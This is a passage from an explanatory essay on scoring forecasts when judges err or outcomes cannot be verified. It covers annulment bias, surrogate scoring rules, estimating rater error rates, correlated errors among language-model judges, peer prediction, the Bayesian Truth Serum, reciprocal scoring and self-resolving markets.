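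The program's main weakness is that it almost never annuls questions that have no answer. The human checker annulled three of the 100 questions, and the program had caught only one of them. At that rate, about 45 of the 1,499 questions should have been annulled, but only five were. The Gemini agents alone would have annulled none. Bosse and colleagues attribute this to the Gemini agents accepting search results without checking whether the criterion allows that source. For example, one question asked whether a government web page had listed any grants between October and December. Gemini checked the current page, found a recent "last updated" date and gave a verdict. Opus either looked up archived copies or reported that it couldn't verify the answer.

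The agents also struggle to establish that something didn't happen. If the United States had attacked Greenland, the news would have reported it, so a lack of reports is good evidence that it didn't. A lack of reports is much weaker evidence on whether the US Treasury added five names to a sanctions list, and the agents got that question wrong because they couldn't easily search the database.

The three agents are also not independent judges. The two with identical instructions disagreed with each other 70 times, while each disagreed with the third, which had different instructions, at least 100 times. A majority vote removes random slips but not mistakes that the agents share. Gemini 3 Pro was also the most accurate forecaster in the same test, so it may have received credit for misreading a criterion the same way when forecasting and when judging. Only two verdicts in 100 were plainly wrong,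 so this can't explain much of its score, but a different company's model would have been a safer judge.

Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 4% of their questions should have been annulled, compared with about 8% at Metaculus, and take this as evidence that their questions are at least as good. The comparison is weak because the interval around the 4% runs from 1.1% to 8.4%, which includes the Metaculus figure. Their questions also ran for less than three months, which left little time for a source to disappear. When outside forecasters reviewed 149 of the questions, they rejected 12, or 8%, as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

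### How annulment can bias the scores

Annulling questions can bias forecasters' records, even though it treats every forecaster alike. Judges annul questions because something is unusual about them, and forecasters may have done unusually well or badly on those questions. If the annulled questions were a random sample, annulment would only make the records shorter.

Suppose two forecasters predict that each of twenty negotiations will fail, one with 90% confidence every time and the other with 70%. Fourteen clearly fail, two clearly succeed, and four are adjourned, and people disagree about whether those count as failures. The table shows the forecasters' average Brier scores under three rulings on the four adjournments.

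| Ruling on the four arguable cases | 90% forecaster | 70% forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| The talks did not fail | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Annulled | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| The talks failed | 0.09 | 0.13 |

If the talks did not in fact fail, the cautious forecaster was better, but annulment makes the bold one the winner. It removes four of her six misses. Write *v* for the share of questions that the judge annuls, and $\bar S$ for a forecaster's average score. Then

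$$\bar S_{\text{kept}}-\bar S_{\text{all}}=v\,(\bar S_{\text{kept}}-\bar S_{\text{void}})$$

For the bold forecaster, *v* is 0.2 and her average scores are 0.11 on the questions kept and 0.81 on the void ones. Annulment therefore improves her score by 0.14, compared with only 0.07 for the cautious forecaster.

When few questions are void, the bias is usually small. In the FutureSearch test, Gemini 3 Pro had a Brier score of 0.134 and the next best model, OpenAI's GPT-5, had 0.149. If those scores had left out 4% of the questions as void, GPT-5 would have had to beat Gemini by an average of 0.36 on the missing questions to draw level overall, which is hardly plausible. The risk of bias is greater in a study like Lehner and colleagues', where about a fifth of the events never got a usable verdict.

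Annulment can also change how often events seem to happen. Suppose 30 of 100 events happen and a judge confirms them all. Of the 70 that don't happen, he can't verify 20, so he annuls those questions. Events then seem to happen 30 times in 80, or 37.5% of the time. If a forecaster said 30% every time, her forecasts were perfectly calibrated but look too low. If she foresees the annulments, she gets the best expected score under a proper scoring rule by reporting 37.5%, because annulled questions aren't scored.

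A judge with a stake in the result can favour a method by annulling some of its misses, without scoring any miss as a hit. If a method is right half the time and the judge annuls half its misses, its hit rate on the remaining questions rises to two-thirds. Its chance of ten hits in the next ten scored predictions rises from 0.1% to 1.7%.

A scorer can guard against this by having someone who hasn't seen the forecasts decide which questions are void. The scorer can also publish the results with every void question counted first as "Yes" and then as "No", as in the first and last rows of the table. If the same forecaster wins both times, voiding the questions probably didn't change who won, though counting some as "Yes" and others as "No" could still produce a different winner.

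Augur, another prediction market, let people bet on whether a question would be annulled. Gil explains that a high price for the "invalid" contract helped forecasters avoid badly worded questions, and that buying the contract let them insure against wasted effort. But in an earlier version of Augur, people deliberately launched invalid questions and profited from them.

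## Correcting scores for mistakes by the judge

Even when a question has a clear answer, the judge can get it wrong. A scorer who knows how often this happens can correct a forecaster's average score without knowing which verdicts were mistaken.

Write *y* for the truth and *z* for the verdict, both coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The judge has two error rates:

$$e_0=P(z=1\mid y=0)\qquad\text{and}\qquad e_1=P(z=0\mid y=1)$$

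The rate $e_0$ is how often the judge says an event happened when it didn't, and $e_1$ is how often he says it didn't happen when it did.

### What an ordinary score rewards

Because a proper score rewards forecasters for predicting the verdict, it gives them a reason to allow for the judge's mistakes. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has an 80% chance, and both error rates are 10%. The judge will say that it happened with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, so she gets the best expected Brier score by reporting 74%. For any belief *q*, the best report is

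$$e_0+(1-e_0-e_1)\,q$$

When the two error rates are equal, this is always closer to 50% than her real belief.

This can rank the wrong forecaster first. If 80% of the events in a long series happen, a forecaster who always says 80% has a better average score against the truth (0.160) than one who always says 74% (0.164). But the forecaster who says 74% scores better against the verdicts, with 0.192 to the other's 0.196.

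Ferro (2017), in *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error*, describes this problem in weather forecasting, with tornadoes and ice on aircraft among his examples. He also points out that scores change when the quality of the observations changes. If the judge in the example cut his error rates from 10% to 5%, the first forecaster's average score would improve from 0.196 to 0.178, though her forecasts would be no better.

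### The surrogate score

Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, adapt a machine learning method for learning from mislabelled examples. They replace the ordinary score with a surrogate score, which depends on the verdict but has the same average as a score based on the truth.

Let *S*(*p*, 1) and *S*(*p*, 0) be the ordinary scores for a forecast of *p* when the event happens and when it doesn't. The surrogate score needs one value for each verdict, $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_0$. If the event happened, the judge says so with probability $1-e_1$, and the average should be *S*(*p*, 1). If it didn't happen, he says that it did with probability $e_0$, and the average should be *S*(*p*, 0). This gives two equations:

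$$(1-e_1)\,\varphi_1+e_1\,\varphi_0=S(p,1)$$

$$e_0\,\varphi_1+(1-e_0)\,\varphi_0=S(p,0)$$

Solving them gives

$$\varphi_1=\frac{(1-e_0)\,S(p,1)-e_1\,S(p,0)}{1-e_0-e_1}\qquad \varphi_0=\frac{(1-e_1)\,S(p,0)-e_0\,S(p,1)}{1-e_0-e_1}$$

For a forecast of 80%, the ordinary Brier scores are 0.04 and 0.64. With both error rates at 0.1, the surrogate scores are

$$\varphi_1=\frac{0.9\times0.04-0.1\times0.64}{0.8}=-0.035\qquad \varphi_0=\frac{0.9\times0.64-0.1\times0.04}{0.8}=0.715$$

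If the event happened, the judge says so nine times out of ten, and the corrected score averages 0.9 × (−0.035) + 0.1 × 0.715 = 0.04. If it didn't happen, the corrected score averages 0.1 × (−0.035) + 0.9 × 0.715 = 0.64. Both averages match the true scores, so the forecaster now expects her best score when she reports the 80% she believes.

A score of −0.035 looks odd because it is better than the score for a perfect forecast. It makes up for the occasions when the event happens but the judge wrongly denies it, and the forecaster scores 0.715 instead of 0.04. Surrogate scores are therefore meaningful only when averaged over many forecasts.

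The formula fails when the error rates add up to 1, because the verdict then carries no information about the truth. This happens, for example, when a judge says "yes" to 30% of real events and 30% of non-events. If the rates add up to more than 1, the judge says "yes" more often to non-events than to real events, so the scorer can reverse his verdicts and use those.

### Why the corrected score needs more questions

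With both error rates at 10%, the surrogate scores for the two verdicts are 0.75 apart, compared with 0.60 for the ordinary scores, so the average takes longer to settle. The table shows how many more questions a scorer needs for the same precision as with a perfect judge, if the forecaster always says 80% and the true probability is 80%.

| Both error rates | Score if the judge says it happened | Score if he says it didn't | Questions needed |
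|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 1 × |
| 5% | 0.01 | 0.67 | 1.4 × |
| 10% | −0.04 | 0.72 | 1.9 × |
| 20% | −0.16 | 0.84 | 3.8 × |
| 30% | −0.41 | 1.09 | 9.2 × |
| 40% | −1.16 | 1.84 | 38 × |

Correcting the average can make it less accurate when the record is short. In the 10% case, the uncorrected average is 0.036 too high in the long run, but it varies less than the corrected one. With fewer than about 30 questions, the uncorrected average has the smaller expected squared error.

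The same correction works for percentages. If the judge says that a share *f* of events happened, the estimated true share is

$$\frac{f-e_0}{1-e_0-e_1}$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies this formula, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, to cases where one language model grades another's answers. The grader's error rates come from a calibration set, a sample of answers whose correct grades are already known.

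*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that such estimates become fragile as the judge gets worse. Suppose that half of a model's answers are correct, the judge is right 90% of the time in both directions, and the scorer puts $e_0$ at 5% when it is really 10%. The corrected pass rate is then 53% instead of 50%. If the judge is right only 60% of the time, the same five-point mistake, putting $e_0$ at 35% instead of 40%, raises the corrected pass rate to 60%.

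### Finding the error rates

Sometimes the design of a test gives a good idea of the error rates. In *Replication Markets*, Liu, Gordon and colleagues (2020) had people forecast whether published findings in social science would replicate, meaning that a repeat study would find a statistically significant effect in the same direction. They note that one replication is only a proxy for the truth. If the effect doesn't exist, a standard test at the 5% level finds one in the predicted direction 2.5% of the time. If it does, a study designed with 90% power misses it 10% of the time. With those error rates, someone who gave an 80% chance that the effect was real would get a corrected score of −0.03 if the replication succeeded and 0.66 if it failed. But the 10% depends on the researchers' guess at the size of the effect.

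A panel of historians or a vote of token holders has no known error rates, and checking their verdicts may be impossible. However, the scorer can estimate the rates from how often judges agree. Suppose two raters work independently and each is right with probability *a*. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

$$a^2+(1-a)^2$$

The blind raters in the study by Lehner and colleagues agreed 79% of the time. Setting the formula equal to 0.79 gives *a* = 0.88, so each rater would be right about 88% of the time. But *a* = 0.12 also solves the equation, because two raters who are each wrong about 88% of the time would agree just as often. The agreement rate alone can't rule this out, so the scorer has to assume that the raters do better than chance.

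Liu and Chen use three raters, which lets the two error rates differ. They count how often one rater says "yes", how often two raters both do, and how often all three do. Suppose these frequencies are 52%, 38.8% and 30.76%. They fit a world in which 60% of the events happened and each rater says "yes" to 80% of real events and 10% of non-events:

| | Calculation | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| One "yes" | 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 | 52% |
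| Two | 0.6 × 0.8² + 0.4 × 0.1² | 38.8% |
| Three | 0.6 × 0.8³ + 0.4 × 0.1³ | 30.76% |

The only other possibility that fits is the mirror image, in which 40% of the events happened and the raters say "yes" to 10% of the events that happened and 80% of those that didn't. The scorer can tell which possibility is right if she knows whether most of the events happened.

Liu and Chen tested the method on data from earlier studies in which people answered yes-or-no questions with known answers. Four of the seven datasets appear here.

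| Questions | True $e_1$ | Estimated $e_1$ | True $e_0$ | Estimated $e_0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US state capitals | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| General knowledge | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Skin lesions | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| Art prices | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.57 |

The estimates for state capitals are very accurate. Those for art prices correctly show that people answered "yes" to most of the questions whose correct answer was "no". But across all seven datasets, eleven of the fourteen estimates were too low and none was too high. For the general knowledge questions, the true error rates add up to 0.94, so the answers carried almost no information. The estimated rates add up to only 0.66, which would make the answers look far more informative than they were, though Liu and Chen consider this result reasonable. Questions that mislead many people in the same way would produce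 such underestimates, because the method treats agreement as a sign of accuracy.

### Correcting a calibration curve

Mistakes by the judge can make a well-calibrated forecaster look overconfident. Lehner and colleagues give an example in which 75% of the forecast events happened and the judge's verdicts are 90% accurate. On average, the judge would find that 70% happened. A forecaster who said 75% every time would look overconfident by five percentage points, even though she was exactly right.

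Their correction gives more weight to verdicts on which two raters agreed. They illustrate it with six events from the Iraq intelligence estimate. Two raters both gave a verdict on three of the events and agreed on two, so agreement was 67%, which implies that each rater is 79% accurate. When two such raters agree, the chance that they are right is

$$\frac{0.79^2}{0.79^2+0.21^2}\approx 93\%$$

Five of the six forecasts had inferred probabilities of around 85%, and four of those five events came true according to the raters. Three of the five had a verdict from only one rater, and the correction raises the observed frequency for those three from 67% to 79%. Both raters judged the other two "true", and the frequency for those stays at 100%. The weighted average rises from 80% to 87%. This example illustrates the method, but five events are too few to draw reliable conclusions about the document.

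In the full set of documents, the raters were more accurate and the correction was smaller. Of the 51 events with inferred probabilities of about 90%, the raters judged that 80.4% had happened, and the corrected figure is 84.2%. The correction removes about two-fifths of the apparent overconfidence.

Corrections of this kind usually favour the forecaster, because most forecasters' calibration curves are too flat and the correction makes them steeper. A scorer who is free to choose the error rate can therefore make an overconfident forecaster look well calibrated. If a single rater had judged all 51 events, assuming 88% accuracy would raise the 80.4% to 90%, which is perfect calibration. Assuming 80% accuracy would raise it to slightly over 100%, which is impossible.

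### Mistakes that judges share

Lehner and colleagues assume that the raters are equally accurate, that they are as accurate about events that happened as about events that didn't, and that they make their mistakes independently.

A difference in accuracy between the two raters has little effect on the estimate of their average accuracy. If one rater is right 95% of the time and the other 80%, they agree 77% of the time and the formula gives 87% for each, close to the true average of 87.5%. But the formula overstates the accuracy of verdicts that only the weaker rater gave.

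Shared mistakes do much more harm. Suppose misleading news coverage causes both raters to get the same 10% of events wrong, and they make independent mistakes on the rest. They could still agree 79% of the time, and the formula would still put each rater's accuracy at 88%, when the real figure is 78%. If they shared all their mistakes, they would always agree, and the formula would put their accuracy at 100%.

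Shared mistakes can be common among language models used as judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine models judge about a thousand items. All nine were wrong on 51 of them, but fewer than one such case would be expected if their mistakes were independent. About half of these shared mistakes came from wrongly answering "contradiction", which was the correct label for only 16.5% of the items.

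The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. If *k* judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they are worth about as many independent judges as

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}=\frac{9}{1+8\times0.39}\approx 2.2$$

At that correlation, even a panel of a thousand judges would provide less evidence than three independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten models provided as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges, even when all ten agreed. Using models from different families or varying the prompt style did not eliminate the shared errors.

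Human observers can also all miss the same events. Pocernich's *Incorporating measurement error in skill assessment* discusses the tornado forecasts that John Finley made in the 1880s, when many tornadoes went unseen. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance of a tornado on each of 100 days, tornadoes form on 40 of them, and people see only 20. Raters who consult the same records will all agree that there were 20, so the estimated error rates will be zero. The forecaster will appear to have doubled the true risk, and the correction will change nothing. Pocernich says that a correction for misclassification cannot fix this error.

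Only evidence from outside the panel can reveal such a bias. A scorer could take a random sample of verdicts and check them against better sources, as FutureSearch's forecaster did with 100 of its program's verdicts. The sample has to be random because error rates on easy cases are a poor guide to error rates on hard ones.

### Why error depends on the case

Sport provides good data on how judges' errors vary, because panels mark thousands of performances on the same scale. In *Judging the Judges*, Heiniger and Mercier (2018) studied eight sports, including diving, figure skating and gymnastics. Their diving data alone covered 19,111 dives and 133,777 marks. For each performance, they took the panel's median mark as the best available measure of quality and recorded how far each judge's mark was from it. They calculated how much the judges' marks varied at each level of quality.

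In every sport except dressage, judges agreed most on outstanding performances and least on mediocre ones. In sports with many failed attempts, such as diving and snowboarding, they also agreed well on terrible performances. Heiniger and Mercier explain that judges have fewer chances to differ at the extremes, because very good performances contain few mistakes to deduct and very bad ones may contain little to mark. Part of the pattern may also come from the scale, because when the median is close to the maximum, at least half the marks must fall in the narrow range between the two.

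Judges of forecasts probably also make most of their mistakes on borderline cases, such as talks that adjourn without a date. Correcting for the average error rate can then make scores less accurate. Suppose half of a forecaster's questions are clear and half are borderline. She says 95% on the clear ones and 60% on the borderline ones, and is perfectly calibrated on both. The judge is wrong on 2% of the clear cases and 18% of the borderline ones, for an average of 10%.

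| | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Against the truth | 0.144 |
| Against the verdicts, uncorrected | 0.155 |
| Corrected with a 10% error rate throughout | 0.105 |

The corrected score is further from the truth than the uncorrected one because the correction treats many verdicts against her 95% forecasts as mistakes, when the judge was almost always right about those questions. The scorer can avoid this by estimating separate error rates for clear and borderline questions, as long as someone who hasn't seen the forecasts sorts the questions.

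### Spotting an unusual judge

Heiniger and Mercier also use the spread at each level to rate individual judges. They divide a judge's distance from the median by the usual spread for performances of that quality, square the results, average them and take the square root. A judge who always matches the median scores 0, and one who is always one usual spread away scores 1. Without the division, a judge who happened to mark many mediocre performances would look careless.

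They flag a mark if it differs from the median by more than twice the usual spread multiplied by the judge's own score. If the usual spread is 0.3 points, a precise judge with a score of 0.5 is flagged beyond 0.3 points and an erratic one with a score of 1.5 only beyond 0.9. This helps separate a judge who is honest but imprecise from one who is usually accurate but occasionally favours someone. A prediction market could similarly look for token holders who vote with the majority except when they have money on the question.

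Such checks require a record of who gave which mark. After a judging scandal at the 2002 Winter Olympics, the International Skating Union made judges' marks anonymous to discourage collusion. The economist Eric Zitzewitz found that national bias and vote trading increased afterwards. The union restored the names after another dispute in 2014.

Comparing each judge with the panel's median can flag the only accurate judge if the other judges share a bias. Gymnastics officials can check for this because they use video after the competition to work out a more accurate score.

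### Disagreement without a mistake

In dressage, where riders guide horses through set movements, Heiniger and Mercier found that judges instead disagreed more as the performances got better. They think the simplest explanation is that judges disagree about what makes a performance better than average.

In that case, the spread of marks no longer measures error. The same problem arises when forecasts use vague words. Suppose a prediction says that various devices will be "common", and each turns out to be in 30% of homes. Suppose also that 88% of raters think a quarter of homes is enough, while 12% think it takes more than half. Every rater knows the facts and applies his own reading correctly. Two raters chosen at random will agree 79% of the time, exactly as often as two raters who share one reading and get 12% of the facts wrong. The formula again gives an accuracy of 88%, but it now counts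 the stricter reading as a mistake.

Lehner and colleagues can't fully separate raters' mistakes about what happened from their different readings of the wording, because they deliberately kept phrases such as "major driver" in the statements they gave the raters. Some of the 21% disagreement must come from different readings. Correcting for those as if they were errors favours the majority's reading and hides the other one. It would be better to score the forecasts under each reading, publish both results, and correct only for mistakes about what happened.

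After seeing similar results, the International Equestrian Federation considered more direct remedies for dressage: new guidelines, more precise codes of points and more training for judges.

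## Scoring forecasts when no outcome can be checked

Surrogate scores can correct for a judge's mistakes, but for some forecasts there is never a verdict to correct. Nobody alive today will learn how many people pandemics kill over the next hundred years, and nobody can observe how many Americans would have died of COVID-19 in 2020 under a policy the government never adopted. Whether the smaller country got a bad deal is partly a matter of opinion, so a vote by historians would only show what they think.

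Several methods score uncheckable answers by comparing them with other people's answers. The simplest pays people for agreeing, but this encourages some of them to lie. Suppose a buyer has a bad experience with an eBay seller who has an excellent record. The buyer still expects the next buyer to be satisfied, so if the site pays him for matching the next rating, his best strategy is to hide his bad experience.

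### Peer prediction

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, solve this problem by using each rating to forecast someone else's rating. In their example, a product is equally likely to be good or poor. A good product gives 85% of buyers a good experience, and a poor one gives 45%. A buyer who has a good experience should estimate a 71% chance that another buyer will have one too, compared with 54% after a bad experience.

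The buyer reports only "good" or "bad". The scorer turns his report into the matching forecast, 71% or 54%, and scores it against another buyer's report with the logarithmic rule. The table shows the penalties, where lower is better, and the penalty a buyer should expect after a bad experience if the other buyer is honest.

| His report | Other buyer says "good" | Other buyer says "bad" | Expected penalty |
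|---|---|---|---|
| "Bad" (honest) | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| "Good" (false) | 0.34 | 1.24 | 0.75 |

The buyer still thinks the other buyer will probably say "good". But saying "good" himself would commit him to a 71% forecast that the other buyer will say it too, when he believes the chance is 54%, and a proper scoring rule penalises that difference.

The method requires buyers to have the same initial beliefs about the product and about how often each type satisfies people. The scorer has to know these figures too. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating them from past reviews, which is feasible for an online shop but not for a one-off question about a treaty.

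Honest reporting is an equilibrium, which means that no buyer can do better by changing only his own report. Another equilibrium is for every buyer to always say "good". Each buyer then gets a penalty of 0.34, while honest buyers get an average penalty of 0.63, so the buyers would all score better by agreeing to give uninformative reports.

### The Bayesian Truth Serum

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, removes the need for the scorer to know what people initially believed. Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts what percentage of respondents will choose each answer. Anyone who chose answer *k* then earns

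$$\ln\frac{\bar x_k}{\bar y_k}$$

where $\bar x_k$ is the share of respondents who chose *k* and $\bar y_k$ is the geometric mean of the shares they predicted. Here, higher is better. If 30% of historians say that the smaller country got a bad deal, and the average prediction was 20%, each of them earns ln 1.5, or 0.41. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions of the percentages.

An answer scores higher when it is more common than respondents predicted, even if few people chose it. This encourages honest answers because people reasonably treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think, so someone who holds an opinion expects it to be more common than others predict.

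In the earlier example, buyers who had a good experience predict that 71% of buyers will say "good", and the others predict 54%. If all the buyers are honest and there are very many of them, the scores are as follows.

| | If the product is good | If the product is poor |
|---|---|---|
| Share saying "good" (average prediction) | 85% (68%) | 45% (61%) |
| Score for saying "good" | 0.22 | −0.30 |
| Share saying "bad" (average prediction) | 15% (31%) | 55% (37%) |
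| Score for saying "bad" | −0.73 | 0.38 |

A buyer who had a bad experience thinks there is a 79% chance that the product is poor. He expects to score 0.15 for saying "bad" and −0.19 for saying "good", so he should be honest even though he thinks any other buyer is slightly more likely to say "good".

Respondents must still start from shared beliefs, and Prelec's original proof also requires a sample so large that no single answer affects the percentages. On a panel of five, one answer changes a percentage by twenty points. Jens Witkowski and David Parkes later designed a version of Prelec's method for small groups.

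### Predicting another group's forecasts

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose a simpler method for forecasting, which is to divide skilled forecasters into separate groups and pay each forecaster for predicting another group's median forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to converge on.

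They mainly want to forecast the effects of policies. The organiser of an ordinary forecasting tournament could ask how many people will die if the government mandates masks, and how many if it doesn't. But a government is more likely to mandate masks when deaths are already high, so a forecaster might predict more deaths with a mandate even if she thinks that masks save lives. The organiser therefore has to ask how many people would die with and without an immediate mandate if everything else stayed the same, and nobody can check both answers.

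The forecasters might also converge on an answer that takes little effort. Karger and colleagues imagine that Anna, Bob and Charlie are forecasting pandemic deaths over the next century and win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could all say zero, all say 100 million after a quick web search, or all say 500 million after serious work. All three outcomes are equilibria. The first two stop being equilibria if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the work, and if everyone expects careful forecasters to reach the same number. Choosing people with good records makes the first condition plausible, but the second may not hold because careful people often disagree about the next century.

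A forecaster may also ignore useful evidence if she thinks the other group hasn't seen it. The proposed remedy is to use large groups. If each of fifty people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%. That figure depends on independence, because fifty people who can't read the article's language will probably all miss it.

### What happened when the truth was known

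Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions whose answers would soon be known. In early June 2021, they asked 1,284 people recruited online to forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the temperature in New York. Participants gave a median forecast and four other percentiles for each quantity.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups and offered each group five $100 prizes. One group competed on accuracy. Another competed on closeness to the forecasts of 17 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in an earlier tournament funded by the US government. In the third, a lottery decided who won. The table gives each group's median error, measured in standard deviations from the lottery group's average, where lower is better.

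| Group | People | Error of median forecasts | Error of all five percentiles | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Scored on accuracy | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Scored against superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

On the main measure, scoring people against the superforecasters worked almost exactly as well as scoring them on the outcome. On the measure that used all five percentiles, its improvement over the lottery group was only about two-thirds as large as that from outcome scoring, a statistically significant difference.

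The experiment is good evidence that people work harder and forecast better when they are trying to match a skilled panel. But the superforecasters were competing for a prize for accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when nobody's score depends on the outcome, which is the situation the method is meant for.

A second study came closer to that situation. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen forecasters with excellent records predicted US deaths from COVID-19 as things stood and under each of thirteen policies or combinations of policies. Each forecaster's bonus depended on the other team's median. The teams didn't communicate, but they ranked the policies very similarly by how many lives they would save in 2020, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Their joint forecast was that a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order would together prevent more than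 40,000 deaths that year.

The forecasts of how many people would die without a sudden change of policy could be checked against actual deaths. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the official count was just under 379,000. The median forecast for 2021 was about 110,000, roughly a third of the deaths recorded that year by the end of September. Both teams had drawn on published models and news reports, so their agreement may partly reflect shared sources. If they expected too few deaths overall, they probably also underestimated how many lives the policies could save, though their ranking of the policies could still be right.

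Later research partly supports the ranking. It found weak effects for contact tracing and bans on large gatherings, which the teams had ranked low. But several studies found little evidence that stay-at-home orders worked, while the teams had considered them the most effective single policy. This comparison is loose because the stay-at-home order in the tournament was stricter than most American ones.

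Of the 19 participants who completed a survey afterwards, 12 said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they had sometimes departed from their beliefs, by about 15% on average.

In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock planned to use reciprocal scoring in tournaments about threats to humanity's survival. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held later that year, asked experts and superforecasters for their own forecasts and for predictions of what others would forecast. Asking for both matters when the groups disagree. If experts put a risk at 10% and superforecasters put it at 1%, an expert scored only against the superforecasters should answer 1%, whatever she believes. Her score would show how well she understands the other group but not which group is right.

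### Markets that settle themselves

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, use a late forecast in place of the outcome. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts and state a probability. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability. The last few forecasters get a flat fee, and everyone else is paid for moving the forecast towards the final one. If the forecast was $q_{t-1}$ when a forecaster arrived, she changed it to $q_t$, and the final forecast is *r*, she earns

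$$r\ln\frac{q_t}{q_{t-1}}+(1-r)\ln\frac{1-q_t}{1-q_{t-1}}$$

Suppose she raises the forecast from 50% to 70%. She earns 0.17 if the final forecast is 80% and loses 0.17 if it is 40%. If she repeats the 50%, she earns nothing. A market in which everyone repeats the first forecast therefore pays nothing, which removes the advantage buyers in the earlier example could gain by always saying "good".

The last forecast should be a good stand-in for the truth because the person making it has seen all the others. But an early forecaster who is scored against it might exaggerate to influence that person. Putting enough people between the two lets new evidence outweigh the exaggeration.

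The paper gives a formula for a number of later pieces of evidence that is always sufficient. Suppose each forecaster has one private piece of evidence that points the right way 70% of the time. With 45 later pieces of evidence, a forecaster expects the final forecast to be, on average, within one percentage point of her own belief, whatever she reports. If the evidence is right 90% of the time, 11 pieces are enough. In the 70% case, an organiser who also wants to pay about 55 people by score should close the market with 1% probability after each forecast.

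The proof assumes that forecasters share the same initial beliefs and that their evidence is independent given the truth. The same independence assumption underlies the corresponding result for ordinary prediction markets. Srinivasan and colleagues had not yet tested their design on people and called such tests the most important next step.

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) is sceptical of a cruder version, an ordinary market that pays out at its own closing price. Without an outcome to anchor the price, such a market is a bubble. One market on whether scientific findings would replicate correctly predicted 75% of the results, and its organisers settled it at the final prices because the replications took too long. But the traders had expected to be paid according to the replication results, so their success is no evidence of how they would trade if they knew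 that only the final price determined their payout.

### Errors that everyone shares

The main objection to all these methods is that they reward some form of agreement, so forecasters lose no points for an error they all share. In the COVID-19 tournament, a forecaster who had correctly predicted 379,000 deaths would have earned a smaller bonus than a colleague who said 280,000, as long as the other team's median was close to the overall one.

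Prelec's method avoids penalizing honest minority answers, but it doesn't show whether those answers are right. If a popular book persuades 60% of respondents that a treaty caused a war, and they predict that only 40% will agree, that answer scores well even if the book is wrong.

A self-resolving market can amplify a shared error. Suppose three forecasters read the same newspaper report, which has a 70% chance of being right, and each treats it as evidence the others haven't used. They will move the forecast from 50% to 93%, though the report supports only 70%. If later forecasters accept the 93% figure, the market will pay all three for their overconfidence.

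Tests of these methods don't settle how serious the problem is. Karger and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which the Bayesian Truth Serum made answers to online surveys more honest, but honest answers can still be wrong. Srinivasan and colleagues describe the experimental evidence on such methods as limited and mixed, with results that depend on how much effort people put in and whether they can coordinate on uninformative answers.

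### Spot checks

One reply is to check some of the answers against reality. Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, work out how few checks are needed when students grade their own exams. The teacher guarantees everyone a minimum grade, say 50%, and retests some of those who claim more. A student who claims a grade of *t* is retested with probability

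$$\frac{t-0.5}{t+\xi}$$

where −ξ is the grade for a false claim. If that grade is zero, the teacher has to retest 37.5% of the students who claim 80%. A student who falsely claims 80% then expects 0.625 × 80% = 50%, which he could have had without lying. If the teacher can give a grade of −100% for a false claim, retesting 17% is enough. The saving has a cost, because students who deserve less than 50% still get it.

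A retest shows what a student can do, but no check today can show what will happen in 2100. The organiser can check only other questions, and forecasters may be able to tell which questions those are. A policy question is easier to check, because a government could try the policy in a few randomly chosen towns.

Even when forecasters can't tell which answers will be checked, rare checks leave dissenters with a strong reason to follow the crowd. Suppose the organiser checks an answer with probability *c* and uses the Brier score. Otherwise he scores it by its squared distance from the other group's median, *m*. A forecaster who believes *q* and can predict *m* does best to report

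$$c\,q+(1-c)\,m$$

If a forecaster believes the probability is 60% and the other group's median is 20%, she should report 24% when the organiser checks one answer in ten, and 40% when he checks half.

Spot checks still help measure shared error. If two teams agree closely but are both wrong on most of the checked questions, a reader has good reason to distrust their agreement on the rest.

### Mixed questions and partial resolution

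The 2022 plan by Karger and colleagues therefore combines questions that can be checked with questions that can't. When forecasters answer a question that will take years to resolve, they also predict the other team's median, which gives them feedback within days. The organisers can later see whether people who predicted the other team well also predicted the event well. Forecasters also answer short-term questions about early warning signs of the long-term risk. The plan treats scores based on other people's forecasts as imperfect substitutes that need to be validated, for example by testing whether they predict measurable outcomes. However, a method that works for forecasts about next year may not work for forecasts about the next century.

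Partial resolution makes use of whatever reality has already revealed. Suppose forecasters give probabilities for the year in which people first land on Mars. If nobody has landed by the end of 2035, the date is still unknown, but everyone who expected an earlier landing has already been wrong to some extent. The logarithmic score divides neatly into what is known and what isn't:

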